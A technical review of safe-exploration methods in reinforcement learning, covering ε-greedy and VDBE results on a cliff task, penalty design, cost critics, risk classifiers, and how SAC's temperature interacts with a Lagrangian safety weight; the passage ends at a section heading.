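| Method | Safest setting | Least safe setting |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
| Softmax | τ = 0.04 | τ = 1,000 |
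| VDBE | σ = 1,000 | σ = 0.1 with Q-learning, 1 with SARSA |
| VDBE-Softmax | σ = 1,000 | σ = 0.001 |

At their safest settings, these methods performed about equally well and hardly explored. The safest ε was 0, and the safest σ was the largest tested. If the learning rate was 0.2, as in Tokic and Palm's experiment, a first fall would move the value by about 100 points. With σ = 1,000, VDBE's f would then be only 0.05, so VDBE was safest when it barely reacted to the fall.

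At the least safe settings, ε-greedy and softmax agents kept falling. VDBE with Q-learning did the same once the cliff had grown. With SARSA, VDBE seemed to improve for a while, then got worse again, much as it did in the table-cleaning experiment when σ was too small.

VDBE-Softmax did better, particularly with Q-learning, but the agent still took risks. At σ = 0.001, ε(s) stays close to 1 while the values are changing noticeably. An agent with a 4.3% chance of falling at each exploratory step along the edge has a 59% chance of falling within 20 such steps.

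Ertle also tested a version of VDBE-Softmax that uses REINFORCE exploration control to set σ. It took longer to become safe than the well-tuned methods, especially after the last change, but it was much safer than the badly tuned ones. The thesis calls this version parameter-free, although it still needs a learning rate and limits on σ.

Every combination had to fall several times before it learned to avoid the cliff, so Ertle warns against using any of them in a safety-critical application without dealing with this problem. But many did much better than random movement, so Ertle suggests learning as a last resort for a robot that has no plan for its situation. The robot would still need a signal that it was in danger, and Ertle suggests that pressing the emergency button could produce a large negative reward.

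### Why SARSA stays further from the edge

The way an agent learns its values also affects how close it walks to the cliff. In the standard version of cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and sometimes falls. A SARSA agent learns a longer route further from the cliff and collects more reward during training.

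Suppose the agent moves onto a tile beside the cliff. Continuing along the edge has a value of −8, each of two other safe actions has a value of −10, and stepping off has a value of −100. Q-learning updates the previous action using the best of these, −8. SARSA uses the action that the agent takes next, which gives an average of

0.925 × (−8) + 2 × 0.025 × (−10) + 0.025 × (−100) = −10.4

This makes the tile 2.4 points worse for SARSA than for Q-learning, and the difference accumulates along the route. Over ten such tiles, an agent with ε = 0.1 has a 22% chance of stepping off at random. One row further back, it would fall only after two random steps towards the cliff in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,600 at any given point. The detour adds only two steps, so SARSA gives it a higher value than the route along the edge.

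SARSA therefore accounts for the agent's own randomness, but the distance it keeps from the edge depends on ε. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually falls to zero, both methods learn the shortest route. With VDBE, a SARSA agent could move back to the edge as its values settle and ε falls. If an unexpected outcome then raised ε, the agent's values would at first still reflect the earlier, lower rate of random actions.

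The results on the changing cliff fit this explanation fairly well. In Tokic and Palm's experiment, SARSA did better than Q-learning with all four exploration methods when the exploration parameter stayed the same for a whole episode, but not when it varied from state to state. Ertle found little difference between the two learning methods at the safest settings, as one would expect, because agents that hardly explore nearly always choose the action with the highest value next, so both methods make almost the same update.

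### Why a large penalty isn't a limit

In these experiments, only a negative reward discourages falls, and its size is a guess. If a successful car journey is worth 10 points and a crash −100, driving is worth more than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one journey in eleven. Few passengers would accept a crash risk close to that limit.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of break-even calculation to check published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most cautious one would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

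A designer can sometimes calculate a penalty that is large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that gives the agent a reward of −C at every step forever. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action always leads to the trap within H steps. The best policy will then avoid unsafe actions whenever a safe one exists if

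C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the trap is at most ten steps away, and 1.73 if it may be 100 steps away. The penalty has to be larger when the agent can collect rewards for longer before reaching the trap, so the designer must know H as well as the range of rewards. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so an agent that is still learning, or that sometimes acts at random, can still end up in the trap.

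*ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates a penalty during training that is large enough to make the learned policy minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states. This removes some of the guesswork, but minimising that probability does not necessarily keep it below a chosen level.

Setting a very large penalty can hold back learning, as Ray and colleagues warned, and it may not make the agent safe. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) notes that policies trained with high penalties often still break the rules.

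The penalty weight doesn't always have to be precise. In a grid-world test in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 made almost no difference. But a good weight for one task may not suit another. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that reducing the cost of stepping into a hole meant a larger weight was needed to get similar results.

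Even a well-chosen penalty can't always produce the desired level of safety. Suppose a risky route earns 10 points with an average safety cost of 50, while a safe route earns 6 points with no safety cost. If the limit on average cost is 25, the best policy takes the risky route half the time and earns 8 points on average. With a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the agent should always take the risky route if the penalty is below 0.08 and always take the safe one if it is above. At exactly 0.08, every mix of the two routes scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose an even split.

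Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that for some problems no fixed penalty gives the right answer. They also describe a neural network that needed at least half of its weights set to zero. Finding a penalty that came close to this target took seven full training runs. Their argument applies to non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that a penalty may be suitable for a preference.

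Penalising only the part of the cost above the limit avoids some of these problems but can still allow small violations. For example, suppose an agent earns x points, x must not exceed 1, and the penalty is ρ(x − 1)² for any excess. The best choice is x = 1 + 1/(2ρ), which is 1.05 for ρ = 10 and 1.005 for ρ = 100. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one usually match the original constraint exactly only as ρ approaches infinity, and that large values of ρ can make training noisy and the agent too cautious.

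A separate cost limit lets the designer set the acceptable level of cost directly, and no amount of extra reward justifies exceeding it. But the designer can still choose a bad limit, and *ROSARL* argues that researchers often set it so high that violations remain unacceptably frequent.

Separating cost from reward also changes how a fall affects VDBE. If the 100 points no longer count against the reward, the fall may hardly change Q(s,a), so ε(s) stays low. But the Q-values then no longer steer VDBE-Softmax away from stepping off when it explores. If the agent loses a point on every step and a fall ends the episode, stepping off might even have the highest value. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate of cost to guide both its greedy and its exploratory actions.

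## How can a cost estimate cap exploration in each state?

A cost critic lets an agent estimate the likely cost of a random action before taking it. The agent can then explore often in states where that estimate is low and rarely where it is high. The rule below illustrates how this could work for an ε-greedy agent. It resembles several published methods but is not itself a published algorithm.

### Deriving a cap on ε

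Let b be the highest expected cost that the designer will accept from state s onwards. If g is the agent's preferred action and Q̄c(s) is the mean of Qc(s,a) over all the actions, the expected cost of an ε-greedy choice is

(1 − ε) Qc(s,g) + ε Q̄c(s)

Keeping this at or below b requires

ε ≤ (b − Qc(s,g)) / (Q̄c(s) − Qc(s,g))

The numerator is the part of the allowance that the preferred action leaves unused, and the denominator is the extra cost of acting at random.

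In the earlier cliff example, if a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, Qc without discounting is the estimated probability of falling. If Qc is 0.02 for the preferred action, 0.02 and 0.04 for two others, and 1 for stepping off, the mean is 0.27. With b = 0.10, the cap is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.27 − 0.02) = 0.32.

The agent uses whichever is smaller, this cap or its value-based ε. In the earlier example, a fall raised VDBE's ε from 0.05 to 0.29, which is under the cap, so the cap has no effect. With b = 0.05, the cap is 0.12, which reduces the chance of a random step off the cliff from 7.2% to 3% per visit.

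If the preferred action is within the cost limit and random actions cost no more on average, the agent needs no cap on exploration.

The rule is crude because one fatal action also limits exploration of the two harmless ones. If the agent excludes stepping off from the random draw, the mean falls to about 0.03 and any ε is acceptable. The "safe ε-greedy" algorithm in *Don't do it* (2022) uses safety rules to exclude actions in this way. With continuous actions, an agent can also make its exploratory steps smaller instead of less frequent.

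### When the preferred action costs too much

If the greedy action's estimated cost, Qc(s,g), is already above the limit b, lowering the exploration rate ε may not bring the expected cost within the limit. For example, if the greedy action has an estimated cost of 0.15, the mean across all actions is 0.27, and b = 0.10, even a purely greedy agent exceeds the limit.

When the preferred action has a higher cost than the mean, the formula gives the lowest acceptable ε instead of the highest, because random actions are safer on average than the preferred one. For example, if the preferred action has a cost of 0.5, the mean is 0.2 and b is 0.3, ε must be at least 0.67. A program that treated 0.67 as a maximum would allow values of ε that are too low.

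In both cases, changing the preferred action makes more sense than adjusting ε. The agent can make its preferred action the one with the highest Q among those with Qc at or below b, and recalculate the cap. If no action qualifies, it can take the one with the lowest Qc and not explore. Some methods switch to a separate backup policy at this point.

If the cap stays at zero, Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee no longer applies. Losing it is hard to avoid, because their proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which would include stepping off the cliff.

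### Counting later mistakes

Like Q-learning on the cliff, a cost critic that assumes greedy behaviour from the next step onwards ignores the agent's later random actions.

Suppose the agent has to pass 20 tiles beside the cliff, and one of the four actions on each tile is fatal. A greedy agent never falls, so a critic that estimates costs for a greedy agent assigns 0 to the three safe actions and 1 to the fatal one. The mean cost is 0.25, and with b = 0.10 the exploration rate is capped at 0.4. An agent exploring at that rate has a 10% chance of falling on each tile, which seems to meet the limit, but it falls on 88% of crossings.

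To keep the risk of the whole crossing at 10% with the same ε on every tile, ε has to be about 0.02. The critic must therefore describe the behaviour policy, including its exploration. One way is to train it with expected SARSA, using the capped ε:

Qc(s,a) ← Qc(s,a) + α [ c + γ((1 − ε) Qc(s′,g′) + ε Q̄c(s′)) − Qc(s,a) ]

Here g′ and ε are the preferred action and the exploration rate in the next state. *Safety Modulation* (2025) makes the related point that a cost critic can't use Q-learning's assumption that the next action will be the one with the highest estimate, because the agent chooses its actions for reward.

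Even with an accurate critic, the rule spreads exploration poorly. With b = 0.10 on every tile, it allows ε = 0.4 on the last tile, which uses the entire allowance. On the 19 tiles before it, the cap is zero because the preferred action already has an expected cost of 0.10. A designer who wants exploration along the whole route has to set a lower b on the later tiles.

The cost estimates also lag behind changes in ε, as SARSA's values do. If VDBE raises ε in a distant state, the caps in earlier states are too high until the cost estimates adjust.

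### Where b comes from

A CMDP has one limit d for the whole episode, not a separate limit for each state. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, show how to get one from the other. Their agent learns an ordinary cost critic and a "backward" value B(s), which is the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it reaches s. After each step, B(s) moves towards the cost of the current state plus B of the previous one. For an ε-greedy agent, their condition becomes

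(1 − ε) Qc(s,g) + ε Q̄c(s) ≤ d − B(s) + c(s)

The right-hand side, b, includes the current state's cost, c(s), because B and Qc both count it. If the limit is 20 and the agent has incurred an average cost of 8 by the time it reaches a state with zero cost, b is 12 there.

B(s) is an average, so it doesn't reflect what happened in the current episode. If the limit is 20 and the agent reaches a state with an accumulated cost of 0 half the time and 20 the other half, b is 10 in both cases, even though the agent has already reached the limit in the second. *Safety Modulation* instead adds the actual cost so far to the estimated future cost, which would leave 20 for future costs in the first case and 0 in the second.

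Satija and colleagues prove that if one policy meets the limit, the next one will too, as long as the policy changes slowly enough. In their grid-world test, where episodes last up to 200 steps and a pit has a cost of 10, a policy with an expected cost of 10 could shift only about 0.001% of its probability between actions in one update. The agent they tested was ε-greedy, so it shifts nearly all of its probability at once when its preferred action changes, and the proof doesn't cover it.

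That agent learned with SARSA and explored with ε-greedy, choosing only among actions whose estimated cost was within the limit. It had to cross a 12 by 12 grid in which about 30% of the tiles were pits, passing through at most two pits. Over 20 runs, it kept to the limit better than an earlier method that also used state-by-state limits, but earned somewhat less reward. It still exceeded the limit very early in training, because it started from a random policy and had no reliable cost estimates yet.

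### Setting ε from a risk score

A simpler approach skips the cost critic and makes ε fall in a straight line as a risk score R rises from 0 to 1. Bouneffouf (2014), in *R-UCB*, used this for a system that recommends documents to people on their phones:

ε = ε_max − R (ε_max − ε_min)

With the paper's settings of 0.5 and 0.1, a risk of 0.8 gives ε = 0.18. A situation counts as risky if an unwanted recommendation would be a nuisance, for example while the user is at the office. The risk score combines the place, time and company; the similarity to known critical situations; and how rarely people click on recommendations in that situation.

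In a simulation based on recorded use, this method reached about twice the click rate of a system that never explored, compared with about 1.5 times for a version that set ε by VDBE. This suggests that risk can be a useful signal in addition to changes in value, but the experiment measured clicks rather than harm. Low click rates also raise the risk score directly, so part of the gain may come from exploring less where it rarely leads to clicks.

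The formula has no cost limit either. The exploration rate never falls below 10%, which is tolerable for recommendations, but the agent beside the cliff would have a 2.5% chance of stepping off at every visit.

### Training a classifier to spot danger

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, replace the sliding scale with a yes-or-no decision. Their agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that moves up and down the grid. The method has two phases:

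1. The agent practises on a 10 by 10 grid where collisions do no harm, for 4,000 episodes with ε = 0.6. The program labels a state as risky if a collision followed within two steps. It then trains a classifier to recognise such states from the distance to the obstacle and the directions in which the agent and the obstacle are facing.
2. On a new 15 by 15 grid, the agent learns with ε = 0.2. Whenever the classifier flags a state, a preset safe policy takes over. It waits if the obstacle is approaching, or moves the agent out of the obstacle's path and waits there.

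The safe policy replaces greedy actions as well as random ones, which makes sense because a half-trained agent's preferred action may also be dangerous. Entezami and colleagues compared this with ordinary ε-greedy on three grids, averaging 20 runs of 2,000 episodes:

| Learning method and grid | Collisions, ε-greedy | Collisions, with classifier | Goal reached, ε-greedy | Goal reached, with classifier |
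|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, grid 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 67.9% | 86.0% |
| Q-learning, grid 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 84.9% | 96.5% |
| Q-learning, grid 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| SARSA, grid 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| SARSA, grid 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% | 89.5% | 98.7% |
| SARSA, grid 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% | 90.6% | 97.2% |

Collisions fell by 63% to 94%. On the first grid, more episodes timed out with the classifier than without it (for Q-learning, 7.8% against 3.4%), probably because the agent waited longer.

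The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Only the safe policy could choose to do nothing, so an ordinary agent could stay in place only by turning on the spot. The table also leaves out collisions from the practice phase, which had twice as many episodes and three times the exploration rate. Leaving them out is fair if the agent practises in a simulator, but not if it has to practise on the real robot.

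The classifier was right about 92% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83 when the practice agent used Q-learning. F1 combines the share of risky states the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If missed dangers and false alarms were equally common, it missed about one risky state in six. It also predicts risk only two steps ahead, so it would be little use for a car that needs longer than that to stop.

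### Redrawing risky actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a cost critic to check each action before the agent takes it. The only safety signal is a cost of 1 when the agent fails, which ends the episode, so the limit d is the highest acceptable probability of failure. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy.
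2. If Qc for that action is at or below a threshold, it takes the action. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.
3. If every draw is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest Qc.

The threshold depends on how often the agent has failed recently:

threshold = (1 − γ)(d − recent failure rate)

The paper calls this threshold ε, but it isn't an exploration rate. With d = 0.05, a recent failure rate of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0003. It is this small because the factor 1 − γ spreads the unused allowance over about 100 steps. The method therefore handles the problem of the 20 tiles by applying a strict limit at every step.

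The agent often takes whichever of its 100 draws looks safest. This happens when the recent failure rate exceeds d, because the threshold becomes negative. A failure probability can't be negative, so no action should pass. It also happens in the first round of training, when the program sets the recent failure rate equal to d.

In the practical version, the threshold may make no difference. As the paper describes it, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest Qc among those under the threshold. If none are under the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest Qc overall, so it would always choose the lowest of the 100.

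Unlike a cap on ε, redrawing blocks particular actions and leaves the agent free to explore the rest. But redrawing can't choose an action the current policy never draws, so it may fail to find a safe one.

The critic is "conservative" because it is trained to overestimate risk. An extra term raises Qc for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored experience. Its risk estimates for unfamiliar actions are therefore higher than they would be from the data alone. A Lagrange multiplier also makes the policy safer over time.

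Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks: two driving past traps, two pushing a block with a robot arm, and one walking on four legs without falling. They compared it with an unconstrained agent, an agent with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, a standard CMDP method and an ensemble of critics, using four runs each. Their method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its final rewards were similar or better. The CMDP method and the ensemble also eventually got close to zero failures, but took longer.

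Failures still occurred with d = 0, mostly early on, when the critic was inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. In one of the driving tasks, giving the agent 1,000 examples of safe and unsafe states before training reduced failures substantially, so even a little prior data can help early in training.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update. With the settings used in the experiments, one term in the bound is about 1,400 times the largest change in expected risk that the update causes in any state. A change of 0.01 would therefore add 14 to the bound, which is uninformative once it exceeds 1, unless the critic overestimated risk by about 0.14. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

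### When the cost estimate is too low

All these uses of a cost critic fail if its estimates are too low. If every estimate in the cliff example were half its true value, the estimated cost would be 0.01 for the preferred action and 0.135 for the average action. The cap would rise from 0.32 to 0.72, and exploring at that rate would have a true expected cost of 0.20, twice the limit.

The problem is worse when the agent has never tried an action. If Qc starts at 0 and the agent has never stepped off the cliff, the mean of the four estimates is 0.02, the same as the cost of the preferred action, so the rule doesn't cap exploration.

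*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes another, less obvious reason why cost estimates tend to be too low. When an agent tries to reduce cost, it favours the actions with the lowest estimates, and some of those are low only by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With four such actions, the lowest estimate averages 8.25. Updates then pass this underestimate back to earlier states.

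Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two established CMDP methods with the actual costs over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several tasks.

Training the critic on the agent's own behaviour doesn't fully solve this, because the agent still uses the critic's estimates to choose its actions. If the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated cost, it is especially likely to pick one whose cost is underestimated. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore have good reason to make their critic pessimistic.

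But pessimism can be hard to correct, because an agent that overestimates a danger may avoid it forever and never discover the error. If the agent underestimates a danger, it will eventually try it and correct the estimate. *Safety Modulation* treats overestimation as the more serious error and adds a term to the critic's training that discourages large cost estimates.

### Remembering past hazards

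Gao and colleagues raise cost estimates only near places where the agent has already run into trouble. Their method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and calculates a remembered cost:

c_mem = √( Σ ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

If all ten stored states are identical to the current one, this gives 3.2. If each is at a distance of 0.1, it gives 0.95, and if each is at a distance of 1, it gives 0.1. MICE then normalises the result, multiplies it by a weight β and adds it to the ordinary cost when it updates the critic. The weight rises if the critic has been underestimating the agent's actual costs and falls if it has been overestimating them.

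MICE's critic could supply the estimates for a cap, although MICE itself doesn't use ε-greedy exploration. The remembered cost depends on the state, not the action, so it raises every estimate in that state equally. In the cliff example, adding 0.04 to all four estimates would lower the cap from 0.32 to 0.16, and adding 0.08 would lower it to zero.

The main experiments used four navigation tasks in Safety Gym, in which a simple robot or a car had to reach goals or drive in circles while avoiding hazards or boundaries. The cost limit was 25, and each method had six runs of 10 million steps. MICE exceeded the limit much less than four other methods did, with similar or higher rewards. In four other tasks, where simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit, MICE's average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. The critic's average error was close to zero.

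A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. In two of the navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, and MICE kept to the limit better.

To check whether the memory mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three versions earned less reward than MICE, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Raising the estimated cost everywhere therefore didn't make the agent safer. However, the constants may have been too large for a fair test. If the program added 3 at every step, the total with γ = 0.99 would approach 300, twelve times the limit, and every policy would look unsafe.

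The memory only helps the agent avoid kinds of hazard it has already met, so it can't prevent the first accident of each kind. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in areas such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

The extra cost also fades as training continues. The formula for β includes the factor γⁿ at the nth update so that the critic converges to the true costs. If γ is 0.99, this factor is about 0.01 by update 460, so a hazard that the agent first meets after that would hardly raise the cost estimates.

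## How do the exploration temperature and the safety penalty affect each other?

A cap on ε suits an agent that picks from a short list of actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions, has no ε. Its policy is a probability distribution over actions, and the temperature τ sets how widely it spreads. If the agent also has a cost limit, a second weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, sets how strongly the agent avoids cost. The algorithm adjusts both weights during training, and they can pull the policy in opposite directions.

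### How soft actor-critic sets its temperature

Instead of reward alone, a SAC agent maximises the expected total of

r + τ H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of how random its choice is. For a list of actions with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if it picks among four actions at random. The ε-greedy agent in the first section, which took its best action 85% of the time, had an entropy of 0.59. For given action values, the softmax rule strikes exactly the balance that this formula asks for, so τ means the same as before.

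With continuous actions, entropy can be negative. An action chosen uniformly from a range of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is about −1 when w is 0.37.

As with softmax, the right temperature depends on the units of reward, and a poor one can badly harm performance. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore let the agent find τ by itself. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the agent compares it with the average entropy of its policy:

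τ ← τ + step × (target − H)

Suppose τ is 0.25, the target entropy is 1.0 and the step size is 0.1. If the entropy is 0.6, τ rises to 0.29, and if the entropy is 1.2, τ falls to 0.23. Programs usually adjust a transformed version of τ so that it can't become negative. The usual target entropy for continuous actions is minus the number of quantities the agent controls, so −17 for a robot with 17 joints.

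If every reward is ten times larger, this rule makes τ about ten times larger too, so the agent stays as random as before. But the rule adjusts τ based on the policy's entropy and, unlike VDBE, doesn't depend on whether value estimates are still changing. It doesn't depend on safety cost either. The rule therefore keeps an agent as random as the target even when the agent has nothing left to learn, and it lowers τ for an agent that knows almost nothing if its policy is more random than the target.

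### How the safety penalty adjusts itself

The Lagrange multiplier follows a similar rule, with measured cost in place of entropy:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (cost − d))

With a cost limit d of 25, a step of 0.02 and a starting value of 0.1, three updates might go like this:

| Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0, because λ can't go below zero |

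In the second update, λ rises even though the cost has fallen, because the cost is still above the limit. λ therefore keeps growing until the cost falls to the limit, and by then λ may be larger than necessary.

An agent that uses both rules, often called SAC-Lagrangian, looks for the policy that maximises

Q(s,a) − λ Qc(s,a) + τ × entropy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the temperature is itself a Lagrange multiplier. It enforces a minimum entropy, just as λ enforces a maximum cost. The agent must therefore be random enough and safe enough at the same time, which may be impossible.

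### When the two rules conflict

Suppose an agent has four actions that all earn the same reward. Two are harmless and the other two each have a cost of 1. The limit is an average cost of 0.1 per step, and the target entropy is 1.19. In this example, the policy depends only on the ratio of λ to τ. The table lets each rule finish its work before the other responds:

| | τ | λ | Chance of a costly action | Entropy |
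|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.39 | 20% | 1.19 |
| Cost is above the limit, so λ rises | 1.00 | 2.20 | 10% | 1.02 |
| Entropy is below the target, so τ rises | 1.59 | 2.20 | 20% | 1.19 |
| Cost is above the limit again, so λ rises | 1.59 | 3.48 | 10% | 1.02 |

The larger penalty narrows the policy to harmless actions, and the higher temperature then makes harmful ones more likely again. The penalty and the temperature both grow by 59% per round, but the agent is no safer than before. Reward also loses influence, because the policy depends on action values divided by τ. After ten rounds τ would be about 100, and differences in reward would barely affect which action the agent chose.

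No setting of the exploration temperature and the safety penalty can meet both the entropy target and the safety constraint here, because a policy with a 10% chance of a costly action has an entropy of at most 1.02. An entropy target of 1.0 would have worked.

The conflict is milder if hazards are rare. SAC compares the target with the policy's average entropy over many states, so the agent can be cautious near a hazard and more random elsewhere. Suppose only one state in ten has hazardous actions and the agent can act freely in the others. Its average entropy can then reach 1.35, well above the target, while it stays within the safety limit near the hazard.

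### Lowering the entropy target

The simplest remedy is to lower the entropy target. For safety-critical control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target or a separate safety layer. A designer could also lower the target during training. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) supports this by arguing that the need for exploration should decline as the agent learns. However, the paper uses that argument to justify SAC's usual rule, which adjusts the temperature τ and keeps the target fixed.

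The best measurements come from tasks without a cost limit. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the entropy target for each step with a budget for the whole trajectory. A separate critic estimates the policy's future entropy, discounted like reward. The agent adds this estimate to its current entropy, then raises the temperature τ if the total is below the budget and lowers it if above.

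The separate critic also keeps estimates of future reward from becoming outdated when τ changes. Ordinary SAC includes the entropy bonus in these estimates. With an entropy of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 eventually adds about 10 to every value, although no reward has changed. In a conflict like the one above, where τ keeps rising, ordinary SAC's estimates would always be out of date.

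Zhan and colleagues tested their method, DSAC-E, on eight simulated control tasks with five runs each, and it matched or beat seven other algorithms on all of them. They also added its parts one at a time to an existing version of SAC on a task in which a humanoid robot learns to run:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Existing method, usual target | 10,829 |
| Target 20 times as far below zero | 11,455 |
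| Separate critics for reward and entropy as well | 11,786 |
| Budget for the whole trajectory as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 |

More than a third of the gain came from the lower target alone. This target was chosen because overly random actions easily make this robot fall, which is at least close to a safety problem. With a target 30 times as far below zero, DSAC-E's return dropped to 11,747.

These targets are extremely low. An entropy of −20 per joint corresponds to choosing a force from a range about two billionths of a unit wide. The agent probably never reaches these targets, so τ keeps falling and exploration fades out, much as it would under a declining schedule.

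Zhan and colleagues argue that ordinary SAC requires the same randomness in every state. This is somewhat overstated because SAC's rule uses an average, and a single τ already produces different entropies in different states. A trajectory budget could still help a constrained agent keep its randomness for safe states, but they didn't test this because none of their tasks measured cost.

### Changing how the weights update

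Another option is to change how fast the agent learns. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 or 5. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the cost above the limit. At λ = 5, 0.0003 worked better. A larger λ makes the objective steeper, so the same learning rate produces bigger and less stable changes.

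They therefore reduce the policy's learning rate as λ grows. In four environments, this did at least as well as constant rates, and training was more stable. But neither of the two algorithms they used tunes τ towards an entropy target, so the results show only that λ and the policy's learning rate affect each other. Different speeds also couldn't resolve the example with four actions, because its two requirements contradict each other. The speeds would only determine which requirement the agent misses by more.

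*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) removes the entropy target. After each policy update, the agent estimates how a slightly different τ would have changed its score, which is expected reward minus λ times the excess cost. It then moves τ in the direction that improves the score. The temperature therefore responds to safety directly, and a rise in λ no longer automatically pushes the policy back towards randomness.

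In five simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as other Lagrangian methods or better. It also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee into a cup without spilling. However, the score is calculated for an agent that acts without random noise, so it measures how τ affects the policy being learned but leaves out accidents caused by the noise during training. The method also adjusts its own cost limit, which is useful if nobody knows the right limit but unsuitable if the limit is a firm requirement.

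### A guide that takes over after a violation

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two policies. The first, the guide, trains in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents do no harm. It receives safety costs but no reward for the real task. It is rewarded instead for the distance it moves at each step, which encourages it to explore widely. The designer fixes the guide's temperature, so only the safety penalty weight, λ, adapts during training.

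The second policy, the student, then learns the real task and adjusts both τ and λ. Three things help it to stay safe:

1. The student acts at the start of each episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
2. The student earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose.
3. The weight on this bonus is λ, so the student imitates the guide more closely while it is unsafe and more freely once it is safe.

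The bonus also changes where the student's randomness goes. In the paper's derivation, imitating the guide adds λ to the weight on entropy. Ignoring the cost critic, the best policy is then proportional to

g(a|s)^(λ/(τ+λ)) × exp(Q(s,a)/(τ+λ))

where g is the guide's probability for the action. Suppose four actions have equal values, but the guide gives a fatal one a probability of only 0.1%. With τ = 1 and λ = 0, the student picks it 25% of the time. With λ = 3 the figure is 0.4%, and with λ = 9 it is 0.2%. A larger safety weight still leaves the student free to vary its behaviour, but among actions that the guide considers safe. In practice the student's automatic entropy rule sets the combined weight, so the numbers would differ.

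Yang and colleagues tested this in three navigation tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with ten runs per method. Only their method and one that relied on an expert that had already learned the real task stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The expert-based method failed to produce a policy that was safe without the expert.

Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit early in the two easier tasks and never became safe in the hardest, where the positions of all the objects changed between episodes. The failure in the hardest task may be due to its difficulty rather than to a conflict between the temperature and the penalty, because constrained policy optimization (CPO), which has no such temperature rule, failed in the same way.

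The way the student took over data collection from the guide also affected safety. When the student collected all the data, it broke the safety limit early on but eventually became safe. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student didn't learn a good, safe policy. Gradually handing control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule did not keep behaviour safe in the two harder tasks.

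The limits in these tasks ranged from 5 to 25, so the agent could make a first mistake before the guide stepped in and still stay within the limit. This wouldn't work if the first mistake were as serious as a fall from a cliff. The guide must also face the same dangers in training as in the real task, and the results don't count the violations that occur while the guide is being trained.

### Reacting to the worst episodes

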